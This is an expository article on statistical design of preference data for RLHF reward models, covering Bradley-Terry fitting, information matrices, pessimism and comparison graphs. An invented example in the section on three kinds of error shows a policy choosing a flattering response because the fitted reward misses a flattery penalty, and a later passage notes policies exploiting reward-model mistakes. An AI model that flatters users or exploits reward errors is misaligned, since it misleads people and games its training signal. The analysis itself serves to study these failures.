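# Preference Data and the Accuracy of Learned Rewards: Which Comparisons to Collect, and How to Choose Them from the Current Model

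## Pairwise choices, reward parameters and three kinds of error

Preference learning trains a language model from people's choices between responses. Developers show someone two responses to the same prompt, record which one the person picks, and repeat this many thousands of times. They use the choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A human label usually costs much more than another machine-written response, so it matters which pairs people compare. Statisticians have long studied such questions in the field of experimental design.

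Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered only with the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

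That label is a single bit. It is evidence that the longer answer has the higher reward for this user, but it doesn't show how much higher or why. The two answers differ in the name, the length and the caveat, and a reward model that rewarded only the caveat would fit this label as well as one that rewarded only the correct name. The label also doesn't show that the preferred answer is good, since a user comparing two terrible answers still picks one.

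To get from choices to numbers, researchers need an assumption about how reward produces choice. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing response A over response B to prompt x depends only on the reward gap:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

A reward gap of 0 gives even odds. A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The size of a gap can therefore be estimated only from how often A is chosen over many choices. The model also assumes that one reward function underlies all the labels, which is a real simplification because, as Liu and colleagues stress, annotators differ from one another.

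Collecting a hundred labels on every pair is too expensive, so the labels on one pair have to be used to predict choices on others. A linear reward model does this by describing each response with a feature vector φ(x, y) and setting r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where the reward parameters θ are the same for every pair. For a language model, φ is usually an internal representation of the prompt and response together, with 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. If z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is the feature difference, the probability of choosing A is σ(θ·z), which depends on the two responses only through z.

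Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the θ under which the recorded choices are most probable. If each zᵢ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, the estimate θ̂ maximises

Σᵢ log σ(θ·zᵢ).

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, with no intercept. Comparison i contributes (1 − σ(θ·zᵢ)) zᵢ to the gradient, so it can move the estimate only along zᵢ, the direction in which its two responses differ. It moves the estimate very little when the current θ already gives the observed choice a probability close to 1.

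In practice, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train all the layers, so the features φ change during training. Most of the theory, including *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), holds φ fixed and fits only the last layer.

### What the labels leave undetermined

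Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the reward gaps, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. The shift cannot be detected from comparisons within that prompt, however many are collected. The same is true if the amount added differs from prompt to prompt. The shift does not harm training, because it does not change the preferences among responses to the same prompt. However, the scores cannot be read as absolute grades, because a response that scores 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 5 on another.

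In a linear model, the same limitation leaves some parameters undetermined by the data. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the first weight drops out of the likelihood and every value of it fits equally well. Statisticians handle this with a convention that selects one of the equivalent solutions without adding information about the reward. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) require the rewards within each prompt to sum to zero in the case where each response has its own parameter.

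The scale of the rewards, by contrast, can be estimated from the choices, because doubling θ changes the predicted probabilities. But the scale is measured relative to the noise in people's choices, so a more erratic group of labellers looks the same as a group that sees smaller differences between the options.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the invisible constant to use. RLHF usually maximises average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. The best policy for that objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels in any comparison within a prompt. DPO therefore defines an implicit reward,

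r_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

puts it into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and fits the policy to the labels directly, with no separate reward model. Here θ stands for the weights of the language model itself. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a course, simplifies further by treating the policy's log-probabilities as linear in last-layer features, up to normalisation. DPO then becomes logistic regression on z once more, with a known offset from the reference policy.

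### Three errors that come apart

People who call a reward model "accurate" may have any of three things in mind. Parameter error is the distance between θ̂ and the true value θ⋆, once a convention has removed the invisible constant. Prediction error is the mistake in forecasting new choices. Loss of value concerns the policy that comes out at the end. If r⋆ is the true reward, a policy π has value

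J(π) = E[r⋆(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref),

and the loss is the shortfall of the trained policy's J from the best attainable.

An invented example shows how these errors can differ. Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and flattery, and the true weights are θ⋆ = (2, −4), so people dislike flattery twice as strongly as they like accuracy. Every pair in the dataset differs only in accuracy. With enough labels, the fit finds the first weight, but the second stays at its starting value of zero, so θ̂ = (2, 0). The parameter error is 4, yet the predictions are perfect on new pairs that also differ only in accuracy.

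Whether the error reduces the policy's true reward depends on which responses the policy can produce. If no available response flatters, always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward also gives the highest true reward, ignoring the KL penalty. Suppose instead that the policy chooses between a plain response with features (1, 0) and a flattering one with features (1.5, 1). The fitted rewards are 2 and 3, while the true rewards are 2 and −1. The policy outputs the flattering response and loses 3 units of true reward. Testing the fitted model on this pair would have revealed the error, since it gives the flattering response a 73% chance of winning when the true chance is about 5%. Prediction error is always measured over some population of pairs, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training data can leave out the responses the policy will choose between.

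The standard theorem on maximum-likelihood fitting has this gap built into it. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of parameters, n the number of comparisons, and Σ the average of z zᵀ over the dataset (a version, without the probability weights, of the information matrix in the next section). This looks like a bound on parameter error. But the square of the left-hand side equals the average of ((θ̂ − θ⋆)·z)² over the collected comparisons, which is the mean squared error in their reward gaps. In the flattery case it is exactly zero. The theorem promises good predictions on the kind of pair already in the data and is silent on other directions.

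The same paper proves that poor coverage can cause a loss that more data does not remove. In a problem it constructs with four possible responses, the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. A pessimistic method rates each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, which marks down poorly covered responses. With this method, the loss in the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The general guarantee requires the data to cover the features of the best policy's responses, so pessimistic methods still need well-chosen comparisons.

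A reward model can also predict preferences well but train a policy poorly because its scores are too close together. Benchmarks mostly measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, because the training signal is then almost flat. They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. One of their reward models ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. Over the same amount of training, it raised the true reward much more slowly than models that ranked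 only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

Across the reward signals in that experiment, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of scores on the policy's responses and −0.28 with accuracy on those responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the deliberately squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues warn against treating it as a general rule. They also found that inaccurate reward models tend to do damage later in training, when the policy starts to exploit their mistakes.

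A broader test that included no artificial model gave similar results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of one to three billion parameters, each with 13 different reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to discount errors that are harmless according to their theory. The theory implies that a wrong score on a response the policy almost never produces barely affects training. But giving such responses less weight in the accuracy measure did not consistently improve its correlation with the gain, so they doubt that these errors are a main cause of the weak correlation. They also prove that, surprisingly, scoring a mediocre response too low can speed up training, because the policy no longer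 gets stuck on that response. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, so they explain how this can happen but do not establish how often it does.

Accuracy still matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats it as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. It reports that its scores are a strong guide to performance in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. That makes sense, since picking the highest-scoring response uses only the ranking.

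Loss of value is the error that ultimately matters, but it is the hardest to observe because r⋆ is unknown. Both training experiments used ArmoRM in place of r⋆, so their "true reward" is agreement with another model. This kind of substitution is common in research on preference data.

### The current model, and the loop around it

During data collection, "the current model" can mean either the current reward estimate or the current policy. The reward estimate scores existing responses, so it can rank candidate pairs by how useful a label on each would be. The policy is a distribution over responses, so it can generate new ones. DPO represents both with one network, which is probably one reason people use the term loosely.

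Systems differ in where responses come from and how pairs are chosen. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) takes responses from a fixed pool of 30 open-weight language models, not from the policy that will eventually be trained, and uses the reward estimate and its uncertainty to choose each pair. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several arrangements. In its plain online version, the current policy generates sixteen responses to each prompt, and two are picked at random for the labeller to compare.

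| Procedure | Source of responses | Choice of the pair to label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Reference policy | Random |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | Fixed pool of 30 models | Reward estimate and its uncertainty |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Reward estimate and its uncertainty |

Any gain of the bottom row over the top row could come from fresher responses, better-chosen pairs or both, and only the rows in between can separate the two effects.

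All of these procedures are versions of one loop:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Select a pair for each prompt, at random or with the help of the reward estimate.
3. Label the pair, by asking a person or a stand-in for one.
4. Refit the reward model on the enlarged dataset and, in some versions, update the policy too.

The versions differ in how often they repeat the loop. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, the offline version runs it once. The periodic version retrains both models from their starting points after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 labels. The online version adjusts both models after each batch. A simulator supplied the labels by drawing each choice from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the Bradley-Terry model is correct by construction in these experiments, though it may not be for people.

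The usual argument for collecting labels in several rounds is that training changes the policy, which makes labels on the reference policy's responses less relevant. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) add in *PILAF* that sampling both responses from the current policy is not always the right fix, because the direction that best fits the labels can differ from the direction that most increases J. Han and colleagues, however, use a single round because annotation teams find it easier to work through a batch fixed in advance. They generate a large pool of responses from the reference policy and choose the pairs before any labelling, so they choose without a reward estimate fitted to preferences.

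## How a set of comparisons determines the precision of reward estimates

The precision of a reward estimate depends on which pairs people compare and on the true reward, but hardly at all on which option they happen to choose in each pair. Han and colleagues can therefore choose pairs before anyone labels them. Differentiating the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood twice shows why the individual choices have so little effect on precision.

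### From the likelihood to the information matrix

Take one comparison with feature difference z (A's features minus B's), and let y be 1 if the labeller picks A and 0 if the labeller picks B. The log-likelihood of that label is

ℓ(θ) = y log σ(θ·z) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·z)).

The logistic function has the derivative σ'(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). Using this, the first derivative simplifies to

∇ℓ(θ) = (y − σ(θ·z)) z,

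which is the label minus its predicted probability, times z. The second derivative is

∇²ℓ(θ) = −σ'(θ·z) z zᵀ.

The label y has dropped out. The curvature of the log-likelihood at a given θ is the same whichever response the person picks. Summing over all the comparisons and reversing the sign gives the information matrix:

I(θ) = Σᵢ σ'(θ·zᵢ) zᵢ zᵢᵀ.

Where the curvature is large, the likelihood falls steeply as θ moves away from its best value, so the data rule out even nearby values. Where the curvature is zero, θ can change by any amount without making the labels less probable.

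The link to covariance takes a few more steps. At the estimate θ̂, the gradients of all the comparisons sum to zero. Write G for the same sum at the true value θ⋆. If θ̂ is close to θ⋆, a first-order expansion gives 0 ≈ G − I(θ⋆)(θ̂ − θ⋆), and therefore

θ̂ − θ⋆ ≈ I(θ⋆)⁻¹ G.

Only G is random, and if the Bradley-Terry model is right, each of its terms (yᵢ − σ(θ⋆·zᵢ)) zᵢ averages to zero. A label that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which here equals σ'(θ⋆·zᵢ), so the covariance of each term is σ'(θ⋆·zᵢ) zᵢ zᵢᵀ. If the labels are independent, the covariance of G is the sum of these covariances, which is again I(θ⋆). The covariance of θ̂ is then approximately I⁻¹ I I⁻¹ = I⁻¹, and with many labels θ̂ is approximately normally distributed around θ⋆.

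The matrix appears once as the curvature and once as the variance of the noise. These are equal, and so cancel, only if people's choices are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

The standard error of a parameter estimate is the typical size of its error over repeated datasets. It is the square root of the parameter's diagonal entry in I⁻¹. For the estimated reward gap of a new pair with feature difference z, the standard error is √(zᵀ I⁻¹ z).

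Each term of the matrix is the variance of the label, σ'(θ·z), times the matrix z zᵀ. The variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and falls towards zero as the result becomes predictable. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) illustrates this with chess, where a game between a world champion and a newcomer provides little information about the ability of either. The matrix z zᵀ captures the size and direction of the feature difference z. If z doubles in length and the label variance stays the same, the information quadruples, but all of it still lies along the single direction z.

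A close contest is therefore not enough, because two identical responses are equally likely to be preferred but comparing them gives no information, since z is zero. Lengthening z usually also widens the reward gap, which makes the contest less close. The exception is a pair with large differences that cancel out in the reward, such as when one response is more accurate and the other is clearer.

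The formula depends on the true θ⋆, which is unknown. Researchers substitute the current estimate or, before any labels exist, θ = 0. At θ = 0 every label has variance 0.25, so the formula depends only on the feature differences.

### Two features and one hundred labels

Suppose responses have two features and labellers care about neither, so θ⋆ = (0, 0) and labellers choose each response in a pair with probability 0.5. A developer collects 100 labels. If 50 are for pairs with z = (1, 0) and 50 are for pairs with z = (0, 1), the information about each parameter is 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, which gives a standard error of 1/√12.5 ≈ 0.28. With a 90/10 split, the information is 22.5 for the first parameter and 2.5 for the second.

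| How the 100 labels are spent | Standard error of θ₁ | Standard error of θ₂ | Standard error of θ₁ + θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on (1, 0), 50 on (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 90 on (1, 0), 10 on (0, 1) | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 100 on (1, 1) | undetermined | undetermined | 0.20 |
| 50 on (1, 1), 50 on (1, −1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

A standard error of 0.28 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.55, so after 50 labels on a feature, the developer still can't tell indifference from a preference that wins 63% of the time. With a standard error of 0.63, the developer can't tell indifference from a preference that wins 78% of the time.

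The 90/10 split gains little precision on the first feature compared with what it loses on the second. Ten more labels on the first feature would lower its standard error from 0.21 to 0.20, while ten more on the second would lower its standard error from 0.63 to 0.45. If the developer kept the 90/10 proportions, they would need 500 labels in total to lower the second standard error to 0.28.

When all the labels are collected at z = (1, 1), the information matrix is 25 times a matrix of ones, which has no inverse. The likelihood depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, so (5, −5) fits as well as (0, 0). This design is still the best in the table for estimating that sum. It is a good choice if every future pair will differ equally in both features, but it gives no information about a pair in which one response gains on the first feature what it loses on the second.

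Using both (1, 1) and (1, −1) does better than the even split in every column, because these differences are longer and each label gives information about both parameters. The advantage depends on θ⋆ being zero. With strong preferences, pairs that differ in both features could have large reward gaps, which would make their labels nearly predictable.

A large gap makes each label less informative. At a gap of 3, the better response wins 95% of the time and σ'(3) is 0.045, about 5.5 times smaller than the 0.25 at a gap of 0. If θ⋆ were (3, 0), the 50 labels on z = (1, 0) would leave θ₁ with a standard error of 0.67, and reducing it to 0.28 would take about 277 labels. The normal approximation is also unreliable here. On average, fewer than three of the 50 labels favor the worse response, and there is a 9% chance that none does. In that case, the likelihood keeps rising as θ₁ grows, so the maximum-likelihood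 estimate is infinite unless the fit includes a limit or a penalty.

### Rewards that are not linear

Training all the layers of a reward model, as developers usually do, makes the reward nonlinear in its parameters. Feng and colleagues prove a version of the covariance result that covers this case. In place of z, they use the difference between the gradients of the two rewards,

g = ∇_θ r(x, A) − ∇_θ r(x, B), evaluated at θ⋆.

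For pairs drawn from any sampling distribution, √n(θ̂ − θ⋆) approaches a normal distribution whose covariance Ω satisfies

Ω ≼ C · Σ⋆⁻¹, where Σ⋆ = E[ w(x) · σ'(r⋆(x, A) − r⋆(x, B)) · g gᵀ ].

Here w(x) is an optional weight on each prompt, and C is the largest weight. The symbol ≼ means that the variance in every direction is at most the value given by the right-hand side. If all the weights are 1, the two sides are equal. For a linear reward, g = z, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

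The second derivative of the reward is missing because, when we differentiate the log-likelihood twice, the term containing it is multiplied by the label minus its true probability, which averages to zero at θ⋆.

The reference policy in DPO's implicit reward doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient, and g is β times the difference between the gradients of log π_θ(A | x) and log π_θ(B | x). A pair is informative for DPO if the two responses are close in true reward and the weight changes that would make A more likely differ greatly from those that would make B more likely. Feng and colleagues draw the same two requirements from Σ⋆ and design their sampling method with them in mind.

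The result requires that some setting of the parameters reproduce the true reward exactly, that θ̂ converge to that setting, and that Σ⋆ be invertible. The last condition is hard to satisfy for a network with billions of weights. Each comparison adds one direction to the estimated matrix, so 100,000 comparisons cover at most 100,000 directions, too few to make it invertible. For such a network, the formula is more useful for identifying informative pairs than for computing error bars.

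Guarantees for finite datasets are weaker still. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has a term that grows with the reward's second derivative and doesn't shrink with more labels. They leave open how to remove this term.

### Why the standard errors can be too small

Even with a linear reward, I⁻¹ is a good approximation to the covariance of the estimated parameters only when labels greatly outnumber parameters. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated a regression with 4,000 observations and 800 features, which is enough data per parameter to satisfy some common rules of thumb. For coefficients that were truly zero, the standard deviation calculated from I⁻¹ was 2.66, but the actual standard deviation over 10,000 simulated datasets was about 4.75.

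The estimates were also biased away from zero. In one simulation, the fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times the true ones on average, so the fitted model gave probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Sur and Candès assumed independent features. The features in a language model's internal representations are unlikely to be independent, but *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the theory to correlated features.

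Preference data can easily fall in this range. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, about 20,000 comparisons give the same ratio of five to one. A penalty on the size of θ would change the numbers, but an unpenalised fit would probably be noisier and more confident than the standard formulas predict. The overconfidence would also distort the choice of further pairs. If θ̂ is 1.5 times the true θ, a true reward gap of 2 is estimated as 3, and the label variance is estimated as 0.045 when it is really 0.105. A selection rule that used this estimate would undervalue the pair by more than half.

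Treating the pairs in a ranking as independent comparisons also overstates precision. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, people ranked several responses at once, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of three responses yields three pairs, but if A beats B and B beats C, A's win over C follows from the other two results and adds no information. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the split pairs still converges to the right parameters, though with a larger variance in large samples than fitting each ranking as a whole. When the three responses are equally good, the ranking is worth 2.25 independent comparisons if split and 2.33 if fitted whole. Counting the split ranking as three independent comparisons makes the standard errors about 13% too small.

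Labellers also differ in reliability. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap by a scale s that depends on the labeller's characteristics. If s is known, a label contributes s² σ'(s θ·z) z zᵀ to the information about θ. A labeller with s near zero chooses almost at random, so their labels add almost no information even when the pair is well chosen.

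### A bound for finite datasets

Zhu and colleagues' bound holds for any number of labels and does not rely on a normal approximation. Its full form is

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ),

with probability at least 1 − δ, for d parameters and n comparisons and with Σ as before. The I in this formula is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive number, and ‖v‖_M stands for √(vᵀMv). B is an assumed limit on the length of θ. If L is the limit on the length of a feature vector, no reward gap can exceed 2LB, and the proof takes γ = σ'(2LB), the smallest label variance that these limits allow.

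Leaving λ aside, with Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆, the proof runs as follows:

1. Every label variance is at least γ, so the average loss (the negative log-likelihood) curves upwards around θ⋆. At θ̂ it exceeds its straight-line approximation by at least γ‖Δ‖²_Σ.
2. The estimate θ̂ minimises the loss, so its loss is no higher than that of θ⋆. It follows that γ‖Δ‖²_Σ is at most the gradient at θ⋆ times −Δ.
3. The gradient at θ⋆ is an average of pure label noise, each piece pointing along some zᵢ. This limits the product to roughly √(d/n) · ‖Δ‖_Σ.
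4. Dividing both sides by γ‖Δ‖_Σ leaves an error of roughly √(d/n)/γ.

The bound measures error in a norm that depends on the data because, in the proof, the curvature of the loss and the noise both come from the collected zᵢ. The loss is flat in any direction orthogonal to every zᵢ, so the proof cannot limit the error in that direction.

Dividing the bound above by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ gives a bound on ordinary distance, the length of θ̂ − θ⋆. This eigenvalue measures coverage in the worst-covered direction. In the two-feature example, it is 0.5 for the even split, 0.1 for the 90/10 split and 0 when every pair has z = (1, 1). Liu, Lu and Sun assume that the corresponding eigenvalue in their model is positive. Whether it is depends on which pairs the dataset contains, and a large n doesn't guarantee it.

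Adding λI gives every direction some weight, but it does not solve the problem. In a direction with no data, the bound only limits the error to a constant times B, which adds nothing to the assumed limit on θ.

The factor γ makes the bound very conservative, because the bound treats every comparison as if it had the largest possible gap. If gaps can reach 3, 1/γ is about 22, and if they can reach 10, it is about 22,000. Moving from gaps of 0 to gaps of 3 multiplies the number of labels the bound requires by about 31. The information matrix gives a factor of only 5.5, even when every pair has a gap of 3.

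Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, find the same exponential factor in the theory of online RLHF. Labels are used to estimate choice probabilities, and converting an error in a probability into an error in a reward gap means dividing by σ' at that gap. When the gap is large, σ' is very small, so a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the reward gap. Their online method needs a number of labels that is only polynomial in the range of rewards, partly because it regularly updates the policy that supplies the second response, so that this response does not fall far behind the first. Whether the number of labels grows exponentially with the range of rewards therefore depends on which pairs people compare.

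### Directions with little or no data

A direction that the data never cover can matter if its weight affects which response the policy chooses. In Zhu and colleagues' example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the undetermined weight has no effect on the choice between the two responses. In the flattery example, however, the policy's response depended on the missing weight.

The problem with four responses, in which maximising the fitted reward keeps failing, has a direction that the data do cover, but only once. The features and true rewards are:

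| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The true parameters are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero in every response and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. Of the n labels, n − 1 compare a₁ with a₂ and provide information only about the second weight. The remaining label compares a₂ with a₃ and is the only one that provides information about the first weight.

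The worse response, a₂, wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted first weight is positive, and the fitted reward ranks a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 unit of reward. Another million comparisons of a₁ with a₂ would determine the second weight almost perfectly, but the chance of this mistake would still be 27%.

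The error bound holds throughout. In the norm set by the data, the squared error is Δ₁²/n + (n − 1)Δ₂²/n, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the errors in the first two weights. If the first weight is off by 2 and n is 10,000, that error adds only 0.0004 to the squared error.

Pessimism works here because it uses the same norm to decide how far to trust each response. The parameter values that count as consistent with the data are those within the bound's radius f of θ̂. For a policy whose responses have average features φ̄, the lowest value that any of them implies is

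(φ̄ − v)·θ̂ − f · ‖φ̄ − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹).

The first part is the fitted reward and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. In the four-response problem, f shrinks like 1/√n. The penalty on a₄ shrinks with it, because a₄ involves only the well-covered second weight. For a₁, the coverage term grows like √n, which cancels the decrease in f, so the penalty does not shrink. With high probability the true parameters are among those considered, so the pessimistic value of a₁ is at most its true reward of −0.9, while the pessimistic value of a₄ approaches 0.1.

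The vector v is a baseline that the method subtracts from every response's feature vector. It affects the penalty but not which policy is truly best. With features (1, 1) and (1, 0) and no baseline, the penalty on the first response grows without limit as λ approaches zero because of the weight on the first feature, even though that weight is irrelevant to the choice. If v is (1, 0), the coverage term is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

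Nobody can compute this penalty exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses like those in the dataset. Liu, Lu and Sun apply the idea to best-of-N sampling by choosing the response with the highest lower confidence limit on its reward. They report that this works better than choosing by the point estimate across several settings.

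However, pessimism doesn't supply the missing information. It succeeds in the four-response problem because the data happen to cover the best response well. If the true first weight had been +1, a₁ would have been the best response, with only one label in its favour. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently large n, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times Λ√(d/n), where Λ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's responses. Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed for the same guarantee, whatever the algorithm.

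Collecting the same comparisons again in the same proportions doubles the information matrix and divides every standard error by √2. The 90/10 split keeps its three-to-one ratio of errors, and any direction with zero information still has zero. In all these cases, adding a different kind of pair solves the problem, and a few such pairs are often enough. In the four-response problem, 100 more comparisons of a₂ with a₃ would make the estimated first weight extremely unlikely to have the wrong sign. Different pairs do not help if the labels are misleading, as when people split evenly on a pair because they have overlooked a real difference in quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes such a pair as "hard because hidden".

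## Which responses are compared with which: connected and disconnected datasets

When responses share no features, the reward of each response a is its own parameter, θ_a. Chess ratings and chatbot leaderboards work this way. The feature difference for a comparison of a with b has 1 in position a, −1 in position b and 0 everywhere else, so a label on that pair is evidence only about the gap θ_a − θ_b. If nobody compared two responses directly, any information about the gap between them has to come through a chain of comparisons with other responses.

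The comparison graph records these chains. It has a point for each response and a line between any two that someone compared, weighted by the number of comparisons, m_ab. Multiplying each weight by the label variance gives w_ab = m_ab σ'(θ_a − θ_b). With these weights, the information matrix is what graph theorists call a Laplacian, L. Its diagonal entry for a is the total weight of the lines that meet at a, and its entry for the pair a, b is −w_ab. For any vector v,

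vᵀLv = Σ w_ab (v_a − v_b)²,

where the sum runs over the compared pairs. If v is the same for every response, the sum is zero. L therefore always has an eigenvalue of zero, which corresponds to the constant that comparisons cannot detect. Requiring the rewards to sum to zero removes it. The approximate covariance of the estimates is then L†, the pseudoinverse, which inverts L in every other direction.

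The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is called the spectral gap. It is positive exactly when the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins every pair of responses. If the graph is in two separate pieces, every reward in one piece can rise by the same amount without changing the difference in reward between any two responses that a labeller compared.

Disconnected datasets occur in practice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had language models choose which of two questions to answer. There were ten categories of 20 numbered questions, and each question was compared only with the questions of the same number in the other nine categories. For each model this makes 900 comparisons in 20 separate groups of ten questions. The fit includes a small penalty on the squared parameters, which makes the solution unique by setting each group's average score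 to zero. Differences between category averages are still meaningful, because every category has one question in every group, so adding a constant to all the scores in a group changes all ten averages equally. But the difference between question 3 in one category and question 7 in another depends on the assumption that their two groups are equally attractive on average, which the comparisons cannot test.

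### Connected data without a finite estimate

A connected graph does not guarantee a finite estimate. The estimate is finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten some response in the other. Equivalently, if every label is an arrow from the winner to the loser, it must be possible to get from any response to any other by following the arrows. Ford proved this condition in 1957, and *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) restates it.

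Suppose A beats B in 6 of 10 comparisons, C beats D in 7 of 10, and B beats C in all 8. The graph is connected, and every response has both won and lost, but neither C nor D has beaten A or B. The comparisons between B and C contribute a factor of σ(θ_B − θ_C)⁸ to the likelihood, which is 0.36 at a gap of 2, 0.86 at a gap of 4 and 0.98 at a gap of 6. This factor keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. If C won a ninth comparison, the estimated gap would fall to log 8, or about 2.1.

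Comparing two responses through an intermediate one can reduce the chance of an infinite estimate. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 6, 3 and 0, and a developer wants to estimate the gap between A and C. With 100 direct comparisons, there is a 78% chance that C never wins, which makes the estimate infinite. With 50 comparisons of A with B and 50 of B with C, the chance of an infinite estimate is about 17%.

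### Comparisons as an electrical circuit

An electrical circuit gives the precision of any gap, including gaps between responses that nobody compared directly. Replace each line in the graph with a wire of conductance w_ab, so that a pair with more information conducts better. Then send one unit of current in at a and take it out at b. The resulting voltage difference is the effective resistance between them,

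R_ab = (e_a − e_b)ᵀ L† (e_a − e_b),

where e_a has 1 in position a and 0 elsewhere. This is the earlier formula zᵀI⁻¹z with z = e_a − e_b, so R_ab is the approximate variance of the estimated gap.

The rules for resistors match the rules for combining estimates:

- In series, resistances add. If the only route from A to C runs through B, the estimated gap is the sum of two independent estimates, and their variances add.
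- In parallel, conductances add. Two separate routes from A to C give two independent estimates, and the fit in effect averages them in proportion to their information.
- Adding a wire never increases the resistance between any two points. An extra comparison therefore never increases the approximate variance of any gap.

Chen also notes that R_ab equals the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. He proves that, with enough labels, the squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that grows only with the reward gaps between directly compared responses. The second factor therefore stays small even when rewards range widely, as long as each comparison is between responses of similar quality.

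### Ten responses and 900 labels

Suppose a developer has 900 labels for comparing ten responses, and the responses are equally good, so each label has variance 0.25. The developer could spread the labels evenly over all 45 pairs (a complete graph), compare one central response with each of the other nine (a star), or put the responses in a line and compare only neighbours (a chain). The complete graph has 20 labels per pair, so each wire has a conductance of 20 × 0.25 = 5. The star and the chain each have nine pairs with 100 labels per pair, so each wire has a conductance of 25.

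The total variance is the expected sum of the squared errors in the ten rewards, when the rewards are shifted to sum to zero. It equals the sum of 1/λ over the nine nonzero eigenvalues λ of L. It also equals the sum of the resistances of all 45 pairs, divided by the number of responses. Chen gives this second identity, which makes the total variance easy to compute by hand.

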